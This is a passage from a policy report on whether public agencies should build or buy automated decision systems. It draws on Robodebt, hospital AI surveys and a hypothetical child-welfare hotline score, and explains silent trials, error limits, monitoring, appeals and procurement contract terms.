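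The department had evidence of the problem before it started. Its 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manual calculation, according to a summary of the commission's findings that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released. The summary doesn't give the size of the differences. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, also advised that averaging might not be lawful. Officials then left averaging out of the proposal they sent to Cabinet, which stated that the way overpayments were calculated would not change.

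In the 2015 pilots, about 60% of people did not respond, so averaging was likely to decide most cases. By late January 2017 it had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

Robodebt was developed in-house, but not collaboratively. The designers consulted no outside groups with an interest in welfare, and the commission found a lack of consultation with frontline staff. Nobody had tested the online screens with the people who would use them. The designers left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online. A compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, raised concerns with her managers in 2016 and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017. The commission found that the head failed to engage with her concerns.

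The Australian government expected its Robodebt scheme to save A$4.77 billion, but it saved an estimated A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. The government also refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.75 billion in debts. It later agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. The law firm administering that settlement expects to start payments before the end of 2026, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

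A common argument for building is that an agency can correct software it controls. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of the system as "extremely rigid", with rules that stayed in place until people changed them. Australian officials could have changed the averaging rule at any time. In 2017, after newspapers had reported many false debts, they changed other parts of the process but kept using averages as the only evidence for debts until November 2019.

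Some of them also hid what they knew. The National Anti-Corruption Commission announced in *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officers preparing the Cabinet submission, and the other had misled the ombudsman investigating the scheme.

Robodebt still isn't an argument for buying. Michigan's vendor had promised in its contract that its templates would be lawful, but the letters still went out. Outside advice didn't help Australia much either. The department hired the consulting firm PwC in 2017, but the royal commission concluded that the department's head stopped a nearly finished report because its account of the scheme's faults would be damaging.

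An agency that writes its own rules can publish them without asking a vendor's permission, an advantage Australia failed to use. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended making the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. It also recommended consulting frontline staff and welfare advocates when designing new programmes. An examiner or a welfare lawyer who saw the averaging rule in 2015 could have explained what was wrong with it without reading any code.

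### Which hospitals develop their own models?

The best figures on which organisations can build their own software come from hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyses a 2025 survey of 2,203 American hospitals, 69% of which used predictive AI. Among the hospitals that used it, 74% had models from the company that supplied their electronic records, 68% had some from other companies and 55% had developed some themselves. These percentages add up to more than 100 because a hospital could name several sources.

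The next table compares hospitals that used predictive AI, after adjusting for their other characteristics. The figures are differences in percentage points.

| Comparison | Likelihood of using self-developed models | Likelihood of using the records vendor's models |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system, rather than independent | 43.3 higher | No clear difference |
| Non-profit, rather than government-owned | 17.6 higher | No clear difference |
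| Profit margin in the top fifth, rather than lower | 15.1 higher | 7.0 lower |
| Large, rather than small | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Belonging to a hospital system mattered far more than size in whether a hospital reported developing its own models. A system can employ one team for all its hospitals, so even a small hospital may have reported a "self-developed" model that headquarters staff built. Government-owned hospitals were less likely to develop models than non-profit or for-profit ones, which is discouraging for public agencies.

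Independent hospitals used predictive models from their records vendor about as often as hospitals in health systems did. This is good evidence that buying lets organisations use models they would struggle to build.

Fewer hospitals probably build their own AI than the survey suggests, because the 55% includes an unknown number of adapted commercial products. Richwine and colleagues caution that "self-developed" AI most likely means a modified commercial model, such as one for which staff have written their own instructions. They were writing about predictive and generative AI together, so the caution may apply less to a sepsis score than to a tool that summarises charts.

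Hospitals that used AI from their records vendor reported about 2.5 more uses of AI, out of a possible 16, than those that didn't. Products are easier to adopt when they work within software that staff already have open. But that convenience can discourage a hospital from looking at a competitor's product, and the number of uses doesn't show whether patients benefited.

Buying a model also doesn't guarantee that anyone checks it. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that, in the previous year's survey, 66% of hospitals that used predictive models had tested most or all of them for accuracy on their own patients. Only 53% had tested most or all for bias, and the same share monitored most or all after introducing them. A third did none of these things for most of their models.

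### Between building and buying

An agency that can't build software alone can buy a product and ask the vendor to localise it. Epic's customers did this with the second sepsis model, although nobody has separated the benefit of local tuning from that of the new design. Localisation makes most sense when the agency agrees with the product's purpose and only the numbers need adjusting.

Agencies can also share code. In *Berta* (2026), Baumgart, Hayward and Mitchell describe a tool that records a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the notes. The developers released the code so that other health services could adapt it. Alberta's public health service ran its own version for eight months, and 198 emergency doctors used it for more than 22,000 sessions at 105 urban and rural sites. Commercial equivalents cost $99 to $600 per doctor a month, so buying one for 198 doctors would have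 cost between about $20,000 and $119,000 a month. The health service has to weigh that against the wages of the people who maintain its own tool.

Berta isn't a decision system, and its mistakes are easier to catch because the doctor was in the room and can correct the draft. A screener can't check a risk score that way. A second county that copied the code for a hotline score would save on programming but would still need to fit the model to its own records and test it.

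A university can supply statisticians whom a county could never hire permanently, as one did for Allegheny County. But academics have reasons to prefer building a new model to maintaining an old one for years, and research grants end. The county should know from the start who will repair the software after the researchers leave. Duke has less of a problem because its innovation institute is part of the organisation. It ran its own study of a tool for searching patient records, *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), without outside funding.

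Governments can also save effort by purchasing jointly, which includes piggybacking on another government's contract. According to the Federation of American Scientists article, the median value of a state AI contract is about $1 million, based on more than 600 contracts. A small county with much less to spend has little bargaining power alone. If 20 counties each contributed $25,000, they would have $500,000 to pay experts to compare products before any county signed a contract.

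However, all 20 counties would share any weakness in the contract. A county with unusual records may also end up with a product that suits the other 19 better. The counties could reduce these risks by sharing the price and the expert advice, while letting each county run its own test, set its own threshold and leave the contract separately.

Open Contracting Partnership's *Hacks for better AI procurement* suggests other ways to keep options open. An agency can start by buying only some research or a pilot, and it can keep contracts short because the technology is changing quickly. It can also build its own prompts, models or applications on a general AI product it has already licensed.

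### Does cheaper software change the choice?

Writing an application used to require a team of developers. In 2026 an analyst who can clearly describe what she wants can have an AI system write much of the code. In February shares in software companies fell sharply because investors worried that customers would cancel subscriptions and make their own tools this way, according to The Record.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was more cautious in March. Its technical leaders called such "vibe coding" an "intolerable risk" for many organisations at the time, but also saw "glimpses of a new paradigm" in it, according to Computer Weekly. AI coding tools have improved since then, so the risk may be lower now. A county would still need someone qualified to check the security of hotline software that held the names of abused children.

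General-purpose language models make tailoring easier too. The county could give a model a caller's account and ask it to pick out earlier injuries, who lives in the home and whether the caller saw the child. The screeners could choose the questions and the layout, and nobody would have to train a model.

The county would rent access to the language model, though, rather than own it. Training one takes specialised hardware, and *Buy versus Build an LLM* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the whole development process takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final training run. If the vendor changed or withdrew the model, the county would have to adapt its software and test it again.

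The saving from cheaper code depends on how much of a project is programming. If programming takes up a share *p* of the hours and AI makes it *k* times faster, the remaining share of the work is:

remaining work = 1 − p + p/k

Duke's staff spent about 8,000 hours on Sepsis Watch. Suppose 30% of that was programming (an invented figure) and AI made it ten times faster. The project would still take 5,840 hours, 27% less than before. Even if programming took no time, 5,600 hours would remain, including all the meetings with nurses and doctors.

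AI can also help with some of the other work, such as writing scripts for a validation study or sorting closed calls for experts to review, so the real saving could be larger. But local validation still needs enough cases with known outcomes. If the hotline score predicts removal within two years, the county has to wait two years to see how a new call turned out, even if it can write the software quickly.

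Vendors benefit from cheaper programming too. A company that once sold every county the same product may now be able to afford 40 versions, and a new competitor can enter the market with less money. Tailored systems should therefore become more common, but counties won't necessarily build them themselves.

Cheap software also creates a new way to avoid the safeguards on purchases. A manager at the hotline could make a simple risk score in an afternoon, without a contract, a council vote or even a purchasing card. Someone who knows the workplace would have designed the system in-house, but it might never be tested.

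### Conditions that favour each choice

The choice depends mostly on four things.

| Condition | Buying looks better when | Building or collaborative development looks better when |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Mistakes are cheap, visible and easy to reverse | Mistakes can cost someone a child, their liberty or their income |
| Variation between sites | The records, the law and the right outcome are similar everywhere | They differ so much that the design itself has to change |
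| Staff capacity | The agency can test software but can't maintain it for years | It has permanent developers and experts, or can share them |
| Ease of exit | Rival products exist and the agency can take its data with it | Leaving a vendor would mean replacing other systems too |

The conditions that favor buying often don't occur together. Eye screening has high stakes, but diabetes damages the retina in much the same way in different countries, so a health service with few specialists has good reason to buy a tested product and put its own effort into cameras, lighting and referrals. An office that sorts building-permit applications has lower stakes, but its local rules may be so unusual that no product fits.

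An agency also needs to be able to abandon software it builds itself. If it depends on one programmer, it can be as stuck as an agency that depends on a vendor. It also has to be willing to stop, as Amsterdam was when its welfare pilot went badly. Australian officials continued Robodebt for years even though no contract required them to.

A hotline score has high stakes, and local records and services vary a good deal, but the hypothetical county has few technical staff. It would probably do best to develop a score with neighbouring counties and a university, or to buy one that the vendor will adapt to the county, provided somebody independent can test it on past calls. Without such a test, the county shouldn't use a score yet, but it could start with software that only gathers a family's records.

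## What does an agency need to oversee a system it did not build?

Suppose the county buys a hotline score from a vendor that agrees to adapt it. County staff didn't write the model and may never see inside it, so they need other ways to find out whether the scores are good enough, and to keep checking as the software and the families change. The table lists what they need, roughly in the order they will need it.

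| Need | What it means for the hotline | What happened elsewhere without it |
|---|---|---|
| A record of every system in use | A public list gives the score's version and the person responsible for it | A city employee thought the city had never bought AI, although colleagues knew it had |
| Staff who can read the evidence | Somebody knows what an AUROC leaves out | A city asked vendors for R² without knowing what value would be acceptable |
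| Access to documentation, data and outputs | The county can export every score and the facts behind it | New Hampshire could not say how its child-welfare model worked |
| A trial on local cases | The software scores real calls before any screener sees a score | Illinois sent caseworkers alerts without first testing the model on closed cases |
| Limits on error | Local experts decide in advance how many missed children and needless visits are too many | Michigan issued fraud findings that were mostly wrong for nearly two years |
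| Monitoring and notice of changes | The vendor tells the county before it alters the model | Vendors added AI features to cities' software without notice |
| Reasons and appeals | A parent can learn which facts raised the score and correct them | Nurses in Arkansas could say little more than that the computer had decided |
| A workable exit | The county can leave with its data and its past scores | Illinois struggled to leave a vendor whose platform held its other dashboards |
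| Someone with power to refuse | A named official can reject the product or switch it off | Reviewers in some cities could only advise, and purchases went ahead |

### Keeping a record

Even large organisations lose track of where their software came from. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16.8% of hospitals were unsure in 2024 who had developed their predictive models, up from 1.0% a year earlier. The increase may partly reflect who filled in the survey, but the usual respondent was the chief information officer, who should be the person most likely to know.

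The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025) is a template that American state and local agencies can adapt. It has purchasing staff ask three questions about any technology: whether it uses data to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, whether it augments or replaces human decision-making, and whether the company markets it with words like "personalized" or "adaptive". If any answer is yes, staff treat the product as possible AI. The agency then reviews the riskier systems and adds those it approves to a public inventory.

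The template lets agencies skip the full review for software with "strictly rule-based logic", such as a tax calculator. MiDAS, Michigan's fraud software, followed fixed rules too, so a hurried reviewer might have exempted it, although the handbook also requires a review whenever software automates a decision that people used to check. A county would be safer listing every product that affects how it treats people, whatever technology it uses.

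Agencies also acquire some AI systems in ways they don't think to check. *AI Procurement Checklists* (Zick, Kortz and colleagues, 2024) examines two checklists for buying AI and draws on discussions with officials who had seen them used in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. One official described a welfare case-management system that the agency had not bought as AI, but which turned out to contain an AI component that set the order in which caseworkers saw claims. Another government ran a camera study of parking in a historically over-policed neighbourhood. The study covered one city square, so it cost too little to trigger the full purchasing process. Systems that an agency develops itself often go unchecked too, which mattered in Brazil because the government develops most of its own. Zick and colleagues want every AI system to go through a checklist, if only to confirm that the risk is low.

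Inventory entries need administrative details. The form in the Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* has spaces for the product version, the contract number and a named system owner. Epic's two sepsis models differed so much in accuracy that a patient or an auditor would learn very little from an entry reading "Epic sepsis model".

### Staff who can read the evidence

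Zick and colleagues compare a procurement checklist to a pilot's pre-flight checklist, which helps a trained person remember steps but doesn't enable a passenger to fly the plane. To see how much an untrained buyer might miss, they asked a Harvard research lab to find ways to obey the text of one checklist while defeating its purpose. Most of the lab's tricks relied on reading a requirement narrowly. For example, a vendor might say that its model is too complex to explain, when a simple model would have been just as accurate. Or it might report the age, sex, race and insurance status of the patients whose data was used to build a tool for allocating vaccines, but leave out how many had weak immune systems or worked on the front line.

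A correct figure can also mislead an untrained buyer. Suppose a vendor reports that its hotline score is 90% accurate for both Black and white families, so the software makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 calls about each group. For Black families, 80 of these are false alerts and 20 are missed children, while for white families 20 are false alerts and 80 are missed children. The accuracy is identical, but Black families get four times as many needless alerts, and the software misses four times as many white children who are in danger. Zick and colleagues give a similar example about predicting reoffending. Someone with modest statistical training would ask for separate figures for the two kinds of error, and a social worker could then explain how each affects a family.

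A small county probably can't employ a statistician for one product, but it could share one with its neighbours or borrow one from the state. Some of the governments that Zick and colleagues spoke to had central units for this. Those units handled only a few AI purchases a year, and their staff still found it hard to get other departments to come to them early. They won't be able to handle dozens of purchases a year without many more staff.

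### What the vendor has to hand over

The county needs the vendor's documentation to learn which outcome the model predicts, whose records the developers used, and how they tested the model. It also needs a copy of the information the software received about each family, and every score with its date and the software version.

A county can measure a model's errors without seeing its source code. Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value all come from comparing the model's scores with what later happened, and the county already has the outcome data. It can therefore test the product thoroughly even if the vendor keeps the formula secret. A licence that stops the county from exporting its own scores would hinder testing more than a secret formula would.

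Many vendors now build on language models from other companies, and Kuehnert and colleagues found that these vendors often can't get information about the original training data, even when an agency asks for it. A local trial is even more valuable in these cases because its results don't depend on what the vendor knows.

Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* advises buyers of a finished product to compare the vendor's standard licence with their own requirements before signing. The county could list the records, test results and rights described here, mark which ones the licence provides, and negotiate for the rest.

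### A silent trial, step by step

In a silent trial the software scores real cases as they arrive, but staff don't see the scores. Duke ran Sepsis Watch this way for three months before its nurses began using it. For the hotline, a trial might go like this:

1. Screeners, social workers and a statistician write down the outcome they will count, the threshold they will test and the results that would make the county reject the product.
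2. The vendor connects its software to the county's live records and agrees not to change the model during the trial.
3. The software scores each call as it comes in. It stores the score, the time and the facts it used in a file that screeners, supervisors and investigators can't open.
4. Staff handle the calls as they always have.
5. In the first few weeks, an analyst compares the stored facts for about 50 calls with the families' files. False zeros like those in Allegheny County could show up here.
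6. Once the outcomes are in, someone independent of the vendor matches them with the scores and counts true alerts, false alerts, missed cases and correct silences, for the county as a whole and for each group of families.
7. Experienced screeners read a mixture of flagged, missed and ordinary cases without knowing which is which, then discuss those where they and the software disagree.
8. The official responsible compares the results with the limits from step 1 and accepts the product, sends it back or ends the contract.

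If the county changes the threshold at the end of the trial, it needs to test the new one on fresh cases, because a threshold chosen because it worked best on one set of calls will usually do a little worse on the next. One way to do this is to choose the threshold using calls from the first half of the trial and test it on calls from the second.

Hiding the scores from staff during a test keeps their reactions to the scores from affecting the outcomes. Testing on live calls is better than testing on old records because closed files often contain facts that staff added later, which can accidentally give the model information that no screener had at the time of the call.

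Few counties will run a trial for the two years needed to observe the outcome. The county could instead measure accuracy on closed calls, using only what the files contained at the time of each call, and run the live trial for a few months to check the data feed and count the alerts.

Removals are a biased measure of danger because they mostly happen after an investigator has visited. If screeners turn away a call about a child in danger, the records may show no removal, and a high score for that child will count as a false alert. The same bias makes screeners look more accurate than they are, because they investigated nearly every child whom a court later removed. The county should also count an outcome that doesn't depend on its own visits, such as hospital treatment for injuries.

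During the trial, nobody yet knows whether the warnings mean anything, and families get the same service as before. Some people will still object that hiding a warning about a child is wrong. That objection becomes stronger if early results are very good, so the county should set a date halfway through for an independent person to review the results and decide whether to end the trial early.

Contracts need to allow for all this. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) require a vendor to test the system before delivery against measures set in advance, and to do so in the agency's own environment if the agency asks. The vendor runs that test, so the agency should also ask for the scores themselves and do its own counting. Open Contracting Partnership (2026) suggests tying payments to functions that the buyer has tested. The county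 could hold back most of the price until the trial is over, which would give the vendor a reason to help with it.

### How many cases are enough?

At the Ohio health system in the sepsis studies, 2.2% of patients developed sepsis. To observe 100 true cases, a hospital like that needs about 4,500 patients, because 100 / 0.022 ≈ 4,500. Suppose the software catches 60 of the 100. Its measured sensitivity is 0.60, but another 100 cases would give a slightly different figure. The usual approximation for the uncertainty, at 95% confidence, is:

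uncertainty = 1.96 × √(sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / number of true cases)

With 100 true cases and a measured sensitivity of 0.60, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 0.10. The true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.70.

| Cases in the trial | True cases at 2.2% prevalence | Uncertainty around a sensitivity of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 11 | 0.29 either way |
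| 4,500 | about 100 | 0.10 either way |
| 18,000 | about 400 | 0.05 either way |

An agency with 500 cases a year sees about 11 true ones. If it measured a sensitivity of about 0.60 on those, the product could actually catch anywhere from just under a third of true cases to almost nine in ten. (The formula is crude for so few cases, but better methods still give a range from roughly 0.3 to more than 0.8.) The agency would need nine years to collect 100 true cases.

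The same agency can measure false alerts fairly well, because it has 489 cases without the outcome. If the measured specificity is 0.88, the uncertainty is only about 0.03. After a year, its staff will therefore know how much extra work the software creates but have little idea how many people it misses. They may drop a useful product because its false alerts annoy them, or keep a poor one because it raises few alerts.

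Checking for bias takes even more data. If 20 of the 100 true cases belong to a minority group, the uncertainty about sensitivity for that group is about 0.21. To reduce this to 0.10, the hospital would need around 22,500 patients in total. If an agency finds no significant difference between groups in a small trial, it has probably learned very little about bias.

### Why small agencies should test together

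Ten similar agencies with 500 cases each would together see about 110 true cases in a year, enough to reduce the uncertainty to 0.09. Each could send in four counts for each threshold instead of sharing people's files, but they would all have to use the same version of the software and agree on what counts as a removal.

Pooling results across agencies can hide poor results at one of them. If nine agencies together catch 63 of 99 true cases and a tenth catches 3 of 11, the pooled sensitivity is 66 out of 110, a respectable 0.60, even though the tenth agency seems to be missing most of its cases. That agency might be unlucky. If the software caught 60% of cases everywhere, there would still be about one chance in four that at least one of the ten agencies did that badly. It makes sense to first look for a local cause, such as a missing data field or a form that staff fill in late, before attributing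 the result to the model or to chance.

Agencies already have some means of pooling resources. The GovAI Coalition (2025) counted more than 850 public agencies as members in August 2025, and they share contracts and vendors' completed fact sheets. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that the coalition also help governments exchange their experiences as buyers. Test results would be the most useful to exchange, if vendors' contracts allow it.

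### How many mistakes are acceptable?

The trial shows how often the software is wrong. Local experts have to decide the highest error rate they will accept, and they should do it before they see the results, when nobody has yet spent a year getting the product to work. The limits below are invented.

| Limit for the hotline | Who is best placed to set it |
|---|---|
| The score flags at least 70 of every 100 children whom a court later removes | Social workers and elected officials |
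| It raises no more than 25 alerts a week | Supervisors who will review them |
| No group's false-alert rate is more than 5 percentage points above another's | Social workers, regional experts and families |
| It gives no score if key records are missing | Screeners and records staff |

The limits can conflict. If the county takes 100 calls a week, the example system described at the start would flag 26 of them and catch 80% of later removals. That meets the limit on missed children but narrowly exceeds the limit on workload. The county could find more reviewing time, or raise the threshold and accept that it will miss more children. Either may be reasonable, but because the choice affects the risk to children, an official should make it openly.

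The county also has to decide how to treat uncertainty. If the software catches 75 of 100 true cases, its actual catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.67 to 0.83, so the county can't be confident that it meets a minimum of 0.70. For that, the software would have to catch about 79 of the 100. Requiring this protects children from a weak product, but it also means the county will sometimes reject a good one. With only 11 true cases, the county would reject almost every product under this rule, which is another reason to pool cases.

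An agency also needs something to compare a limit with. The Washington, D.C., Office of Contracting and Procurement's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Procurement Handbook* (2025) says the best way to evaluate an AI tool is to compare it with a human doing the same task. A score that misses 30% of endangered children would be an improvement if screeners working without the tool miss 40%.

### Watching for changes

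Zick and colleagues point out that both checklists they studied recommended monitoring after purchase, but neither specified the methods, measures or schedule. An agency can decide these based on how quickly each kind of information arrives. The hotline could count alerts and missing data every week, check a sample of alerts every few months, and measure sensitivity once a year, or less often if true cases are rare.

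Weekly counts are a crude but quick check. If the score usually flags 25 calls a week, chance alone can move the count up or down by about 10 (twice the square root of 25). A week with 45 flagged calls is a reason to check the data feed.

A model can become less accurate even if the vendor doesn't change it. Zick and colleagues imagine a new guideline that lowers the age for cancer screening, so that tumour-detection software begins to receive scans of younger patients that differ from the scans its developers used. The clinic's staff would be the first to know about the guideline, and someone should be responsible for telling whoever monitors the software.

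The county needs to know before the vendor changes the model. The Council on Criminal Justice (2026) recommends contracts that require notice of any system change. Washington's terms are looser. They give the vendor up to 30 days after a substantive change to update its fact sheet, so staff could spend a month using a model that behaves differently from what the sheet describes. The European clauses require new documents at least after a "substantial modification", defined as an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A vendor that planned from the start to retrain its model every quarter could argue that retraining falls outside this definition. The county would do better with a contract that lists the events that require notice, including retraining and any change to default settings, and lets the county keep the old version until it has compared the two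 on past calls.

### Reasons and appeals

When a county visits a parent because of a high score, the parent needs to know that the county used a score, which facts raised it and whom to ask for a correction. A general description of the model isn't enough, because a parent who learns only that the score depends on earlier reports and benefit records can't tell if the database has attached another family's report to her name.

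An agency may need the vendor's help to explain a decision the system contributed to, and the contract has to require that help. One of the European Commission's clauses obliges the vendor to help explain the system's part in a decision to the person affected, and can extend to the source code and training data. The clause is optional, and an agency that leaves it out may later promise people reasons it cannot get.

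A right of appeal isn't enough, since many people accused through MiDAS never saw the notice. The county should confirm that a notice has arrived, let a person with authority change both the decision and the underlying record, and delay any penalty until the appeal is over. If a child may be in danger, an investigator can't wait for an appeal before visiting, but the parent should be able to correct the file afterwards so that the same error doesn't lead to a second visit.

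Appeals are useful for monitoring too, but they don't show how often the system is wrong. Suppose an agency flags 1,000 people, 40 appeal and 30 win. The share of flags that were wrong is probably below 75%, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and above 3%, because many people with good grounds will have given up or never known they could appeal. To estimate the true rate, staff would have to check a random sample of the flags nobody challenged. The 30 successful appeals are still worth reading together, in case they have the same cause.

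### Leaving the vendor

The Open Contracting Partnership recommends that contracts secure open interfaces that let other software read the data, full access to that data, and help with the transition. Washington's handbook tells agencies to require a transition plan from the vendor before they buy. The European clauses require the vendor to return the agency's data in a common file format and hand over the system's logs when the contract ends. The county needs those logs because a family may challenge a score years after the vendor has gone.

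Rights like these are worth testing while the county and its vendor are still on good terms. The county could export a month of scores and see whether an analyst can read them without the vendor's software. It could also run the hotline without scores for one day each quarter. Allegheny County's screeners caught some of their tool's errors partly because they had learned the job before they had the tool. If newer staff have never worked without a score, the county may be unable to leave its vendor even though the contract allows it.

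### Who can refuse?

These measures help little if the person who finds a problem can only report it. Under the GovAI handbook, a chief AI officer reviews each proposal with the cybersecurity office and can approve or deny it. The chief information officer may pass difficult cases to a committee of elected members. Outside experts and members of the public sit on an advisory group that has no vote. Families would be in much the same position as Amsterdam's Participation Council, which objected to Smart Check and was overruled.

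Bid scoring can also weaken a refusal. Washington's handbook allows up to 75 points for technical quality and 25 for price. If an agency split the 75 points equally among the handbook's three technical factors, and then among the topics within each factor, evidence of performance would be worth 5 points. Suppose one vendor charges $500,000 and gets a "Good" for its evidence (4 points), while another charges $400,000 and gets a "Poor" (1 point). The price formula gives them 20 and 25 points, so if they are equal on everything else, the vendor with poor evidence wins by 26 to 24. The handbook tells agencies to tailor the criteria to each purchase, and they could avoid this result by considering only bids with adequate evidence.

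An agency must be able to refuse a system even after buying it. Washington's contract terms are strong on this point, because the vendor must stop using an AI system immediately if the contracting officer asks. After notice of an unresolved problem, the vendor has 10 days to fix the system or show that it isn't suitable. The county should give the power to refuse to someone who didn't champion the product. It could also have the contract end automatically unless an official confirms in writing that the trial met the limits.

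### Fact sheets and vendor agreements

Agencies don't have to write their questions and contract terms from scratch. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, the GovAI Coalition began in November 2023, after vendors hesitated to tell the city about privacy and data use. Staff elsewhere had the same difficulty, and about 50 agencies came to the first meeting.

The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* includes several questions a county might not think to ask, such as when the model performs poorly, how many records it needs and whether a customer can decline an update. None of these questions is directly about which recorded outcome the model predicts. The maker of the health software could have described its purpose as finding patients who need extra care, and a buyer might never have noticed that the software predicted cost instead.

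The form works best for starting a conversation. In the 39 completed sheets, vendors described intended uses well and their test results badly. When asked about performance, one vendor gave figures for how much time its product saved on writing reports, which are useful but don't measure errors. According to Kuehnert and colleagues, the coalition mainly checks that the sheets are complete. They advise it not to certify products based on the answers alone, and recommend adding independent audits, pilots or tests. GovRAMP's *AI Self-Reporting Addendum* (2026), a newer form for vendors to governments, also relies on vendors to report on themselves, but its section on activating and controlling AI features may help with AI that arrives inside existing software.

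The coalition also publishes a vendor agreement, a set of contract terms for agencies to adapt. Washington, whose handbook draws on the coalition's materials, has a similar addendum to its contracts. The vendor attests that its fact sheet is accurate, and breaking the addendum is a material breach of contract. This gives the vendor good reason not to lie but little reason to be specific, since it could honestly attest to an entry as vague as "collected with proprietary methods."

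### The European clauses and the IEEE standard

The European Commission offers two sets of clauses, a full one for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. They are based on the EU's AI Act but are a working document with no official force. Compared with Washington's terms, the full set has more detailed testing requirements but weaker audit rights.

| | Washington's addendum | European clauses for high-risk systems |
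|---|---|---|
| Error rates | Vendor gives the agency the means to monitor accuracy | Agency writes the required levels into an annex |
| Human override | Staff can overrule any output | Staff can disregard or reverse an output, or stop the system |
| Explanations | Vendor explains which factors influence outputs | Help with individual decisions is optional |
| Audits | Vendor gives access at no extra cost | Once a year or after a substantial modification; the agency pays the auditor |
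| Time to fix a fault | 10 days after notice | A reasonable period that the agency sets |

The annex on accuracy is blank apart from an instruction to describe the required levels. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the article on accuracy "an empty shell". He argues that only a few highly skilled buyers could fill in the annexes properly, and that those buyers would probably have written similar terms anyway. Everyone else will accept whatever the vendor proposes. He also notes that the light version, as published in 2023, had no default terms on audits or corrective action.

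Sanchez-Graells is right about the effect, but leaving the figure blank is defensible. Nobody in Brussels can know how many missed children a particular county should tolerate, and a standard figure would have hidden that choice. Agencies still need help making it. Sanchez-Graells suggests a library of worked-out options for each annex, so that a small agency doesn't have to start from scratch. He would also have an independent authority decide whether public bodies may buy an AI system at all. That would spare small buyers a judgement they can't make well, but a central authority, like a vendor, couldn't see local records and routines.

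The clauses aren't a complete contract either. The 2023 version left payment and acceptance to the rest of the agreement, and the 2025 update changed little. A buyer who wants a silent trial before acceptance has to add that condition elsewhere in the agreement.

The engineering body IEEE's standard 3119 covers the buying process. The IEEE Standards Association's *Why Guidelines and Regulatory Compliance are Needed in AI Procurement* lists its six parts: defining the problem, preparing the solicitation, evaluating the vendor, evaluating the product, negotiating the contract and monitoring it. Starting with the problem lets local experts take part before anybody has picked a product. Judging the product separately from the vendor also helps, because a well-run company can sell a model that doesn't suit the county. The IEEE Standards Association said the standard's planned scope included systems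 that governments develop themselves, which would close one of the gaps that Zick and colleagues found.

Waters and Miller, who helped to develop the standard, describe it as guidance on process that supplements existing law. An agency could complete every stage and still buy a poor system if nobody on its staff could judge the test results. The standard, which IEEE (2025) released in May 2025, is 177 pages long and costs about €167. A city can easily afford that, but the price makes it harder for a resident or a welfare group to check the city's claim to have followed it.

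### How often do buyers check?

The best figures again come from hospitals. Huang and colleagues used surveys of American hospitals from 2023 and 2024, weighted to account for hospitals that didn't reply. These figures show what share of the hospitals using machine learning made each kind of check.

| Check | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated accuracy for all or most models | 62.6% | 70.7% |
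| Evaluated bias | 45% | 56.9% |
| Monitored models after deployment | No figure given | 58.1% |

The trend is encouraging, but about three hospitals in ten had still not evaluated the accuracy of most of their models. Everson and colleagues' figures for the same year were a few points lower, probably because the two studies selected and weighted hospitals differently. Neither set of figures shows how good the checks were. A hospital that looked at 11 sepsis cases and one that looked at 1,000 could both have answered yes. Courts and welfare offices may well check less, because they seldom have the statisticians that a hospital has.

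A buyer doesn't always ask for better contract terms after a public failure. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Michigan's original $52 million contract for MiDAS had no meaningful terms on transparency, bias testing or independent audits, and that the $78 million contract for its replacement has none either. Better terms alone might not have prevented the first failure, since Michigan's staff could have opened the files and checked the fraud findings but did not. But they would have given an outside auditor the right to do so.

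## What do current rules require of public buyers?

Governments regulate how public bodies buy and use AI, but they mostly leave it to the buyer, such as a county, to decide whether to require a silent trial, set error limits and reserve the right to refuse a product. The table compares six sets of rules as of December 2026.

| Rules | Consultation | Testing in the place of use | Vendor disclosure | Monitoring | Enforcement |
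|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal memoranda | Feedback from users and the public "where appropriate" | Required before high-impact use; the agency picks the method | Contract sets out how the vendor tests | Required for high-impact use | Agency must stop a use that falls short, unless it grants a waiver |
| US General Services Administration clause (language models only) | No duty | Government may test | Notice of some harmful changes within seven days | Government may run its own assessments | Government may suspend use at any time |
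| Connecticut statute | No duty for each system | Discrimination assessment before use | Public inventory names the vendor | State reassesses systems in use | No state agency may start without the assessment |
| Canadian directive | Peer review, except at the lowest risk level | Bias tests before launch | Government keeps the right to access and test the software | Required | Internal government measures |
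| UK guidance and transparency records | Recommended | Recommended | Central departments publish a record of each tool | Recommended | No specific penalty |
| EU AI Act (start date under revision) | Encouraged | Vendor tests; agency checks the data it controls | Vendor states accuracy and known limits | Vendor and agency share it | Fines, from which countries may spare public bodies |

None of these rules would bind an ordinary American county that bought a hotline score. The memoranda cover federal agencies, the clause covers contracts made through the General Services Administration (GSA), and Connecticut's statute covers that state's own agencies. The county would be subject to civil rights law, its own state's law and any policy its elected officials had adopted.

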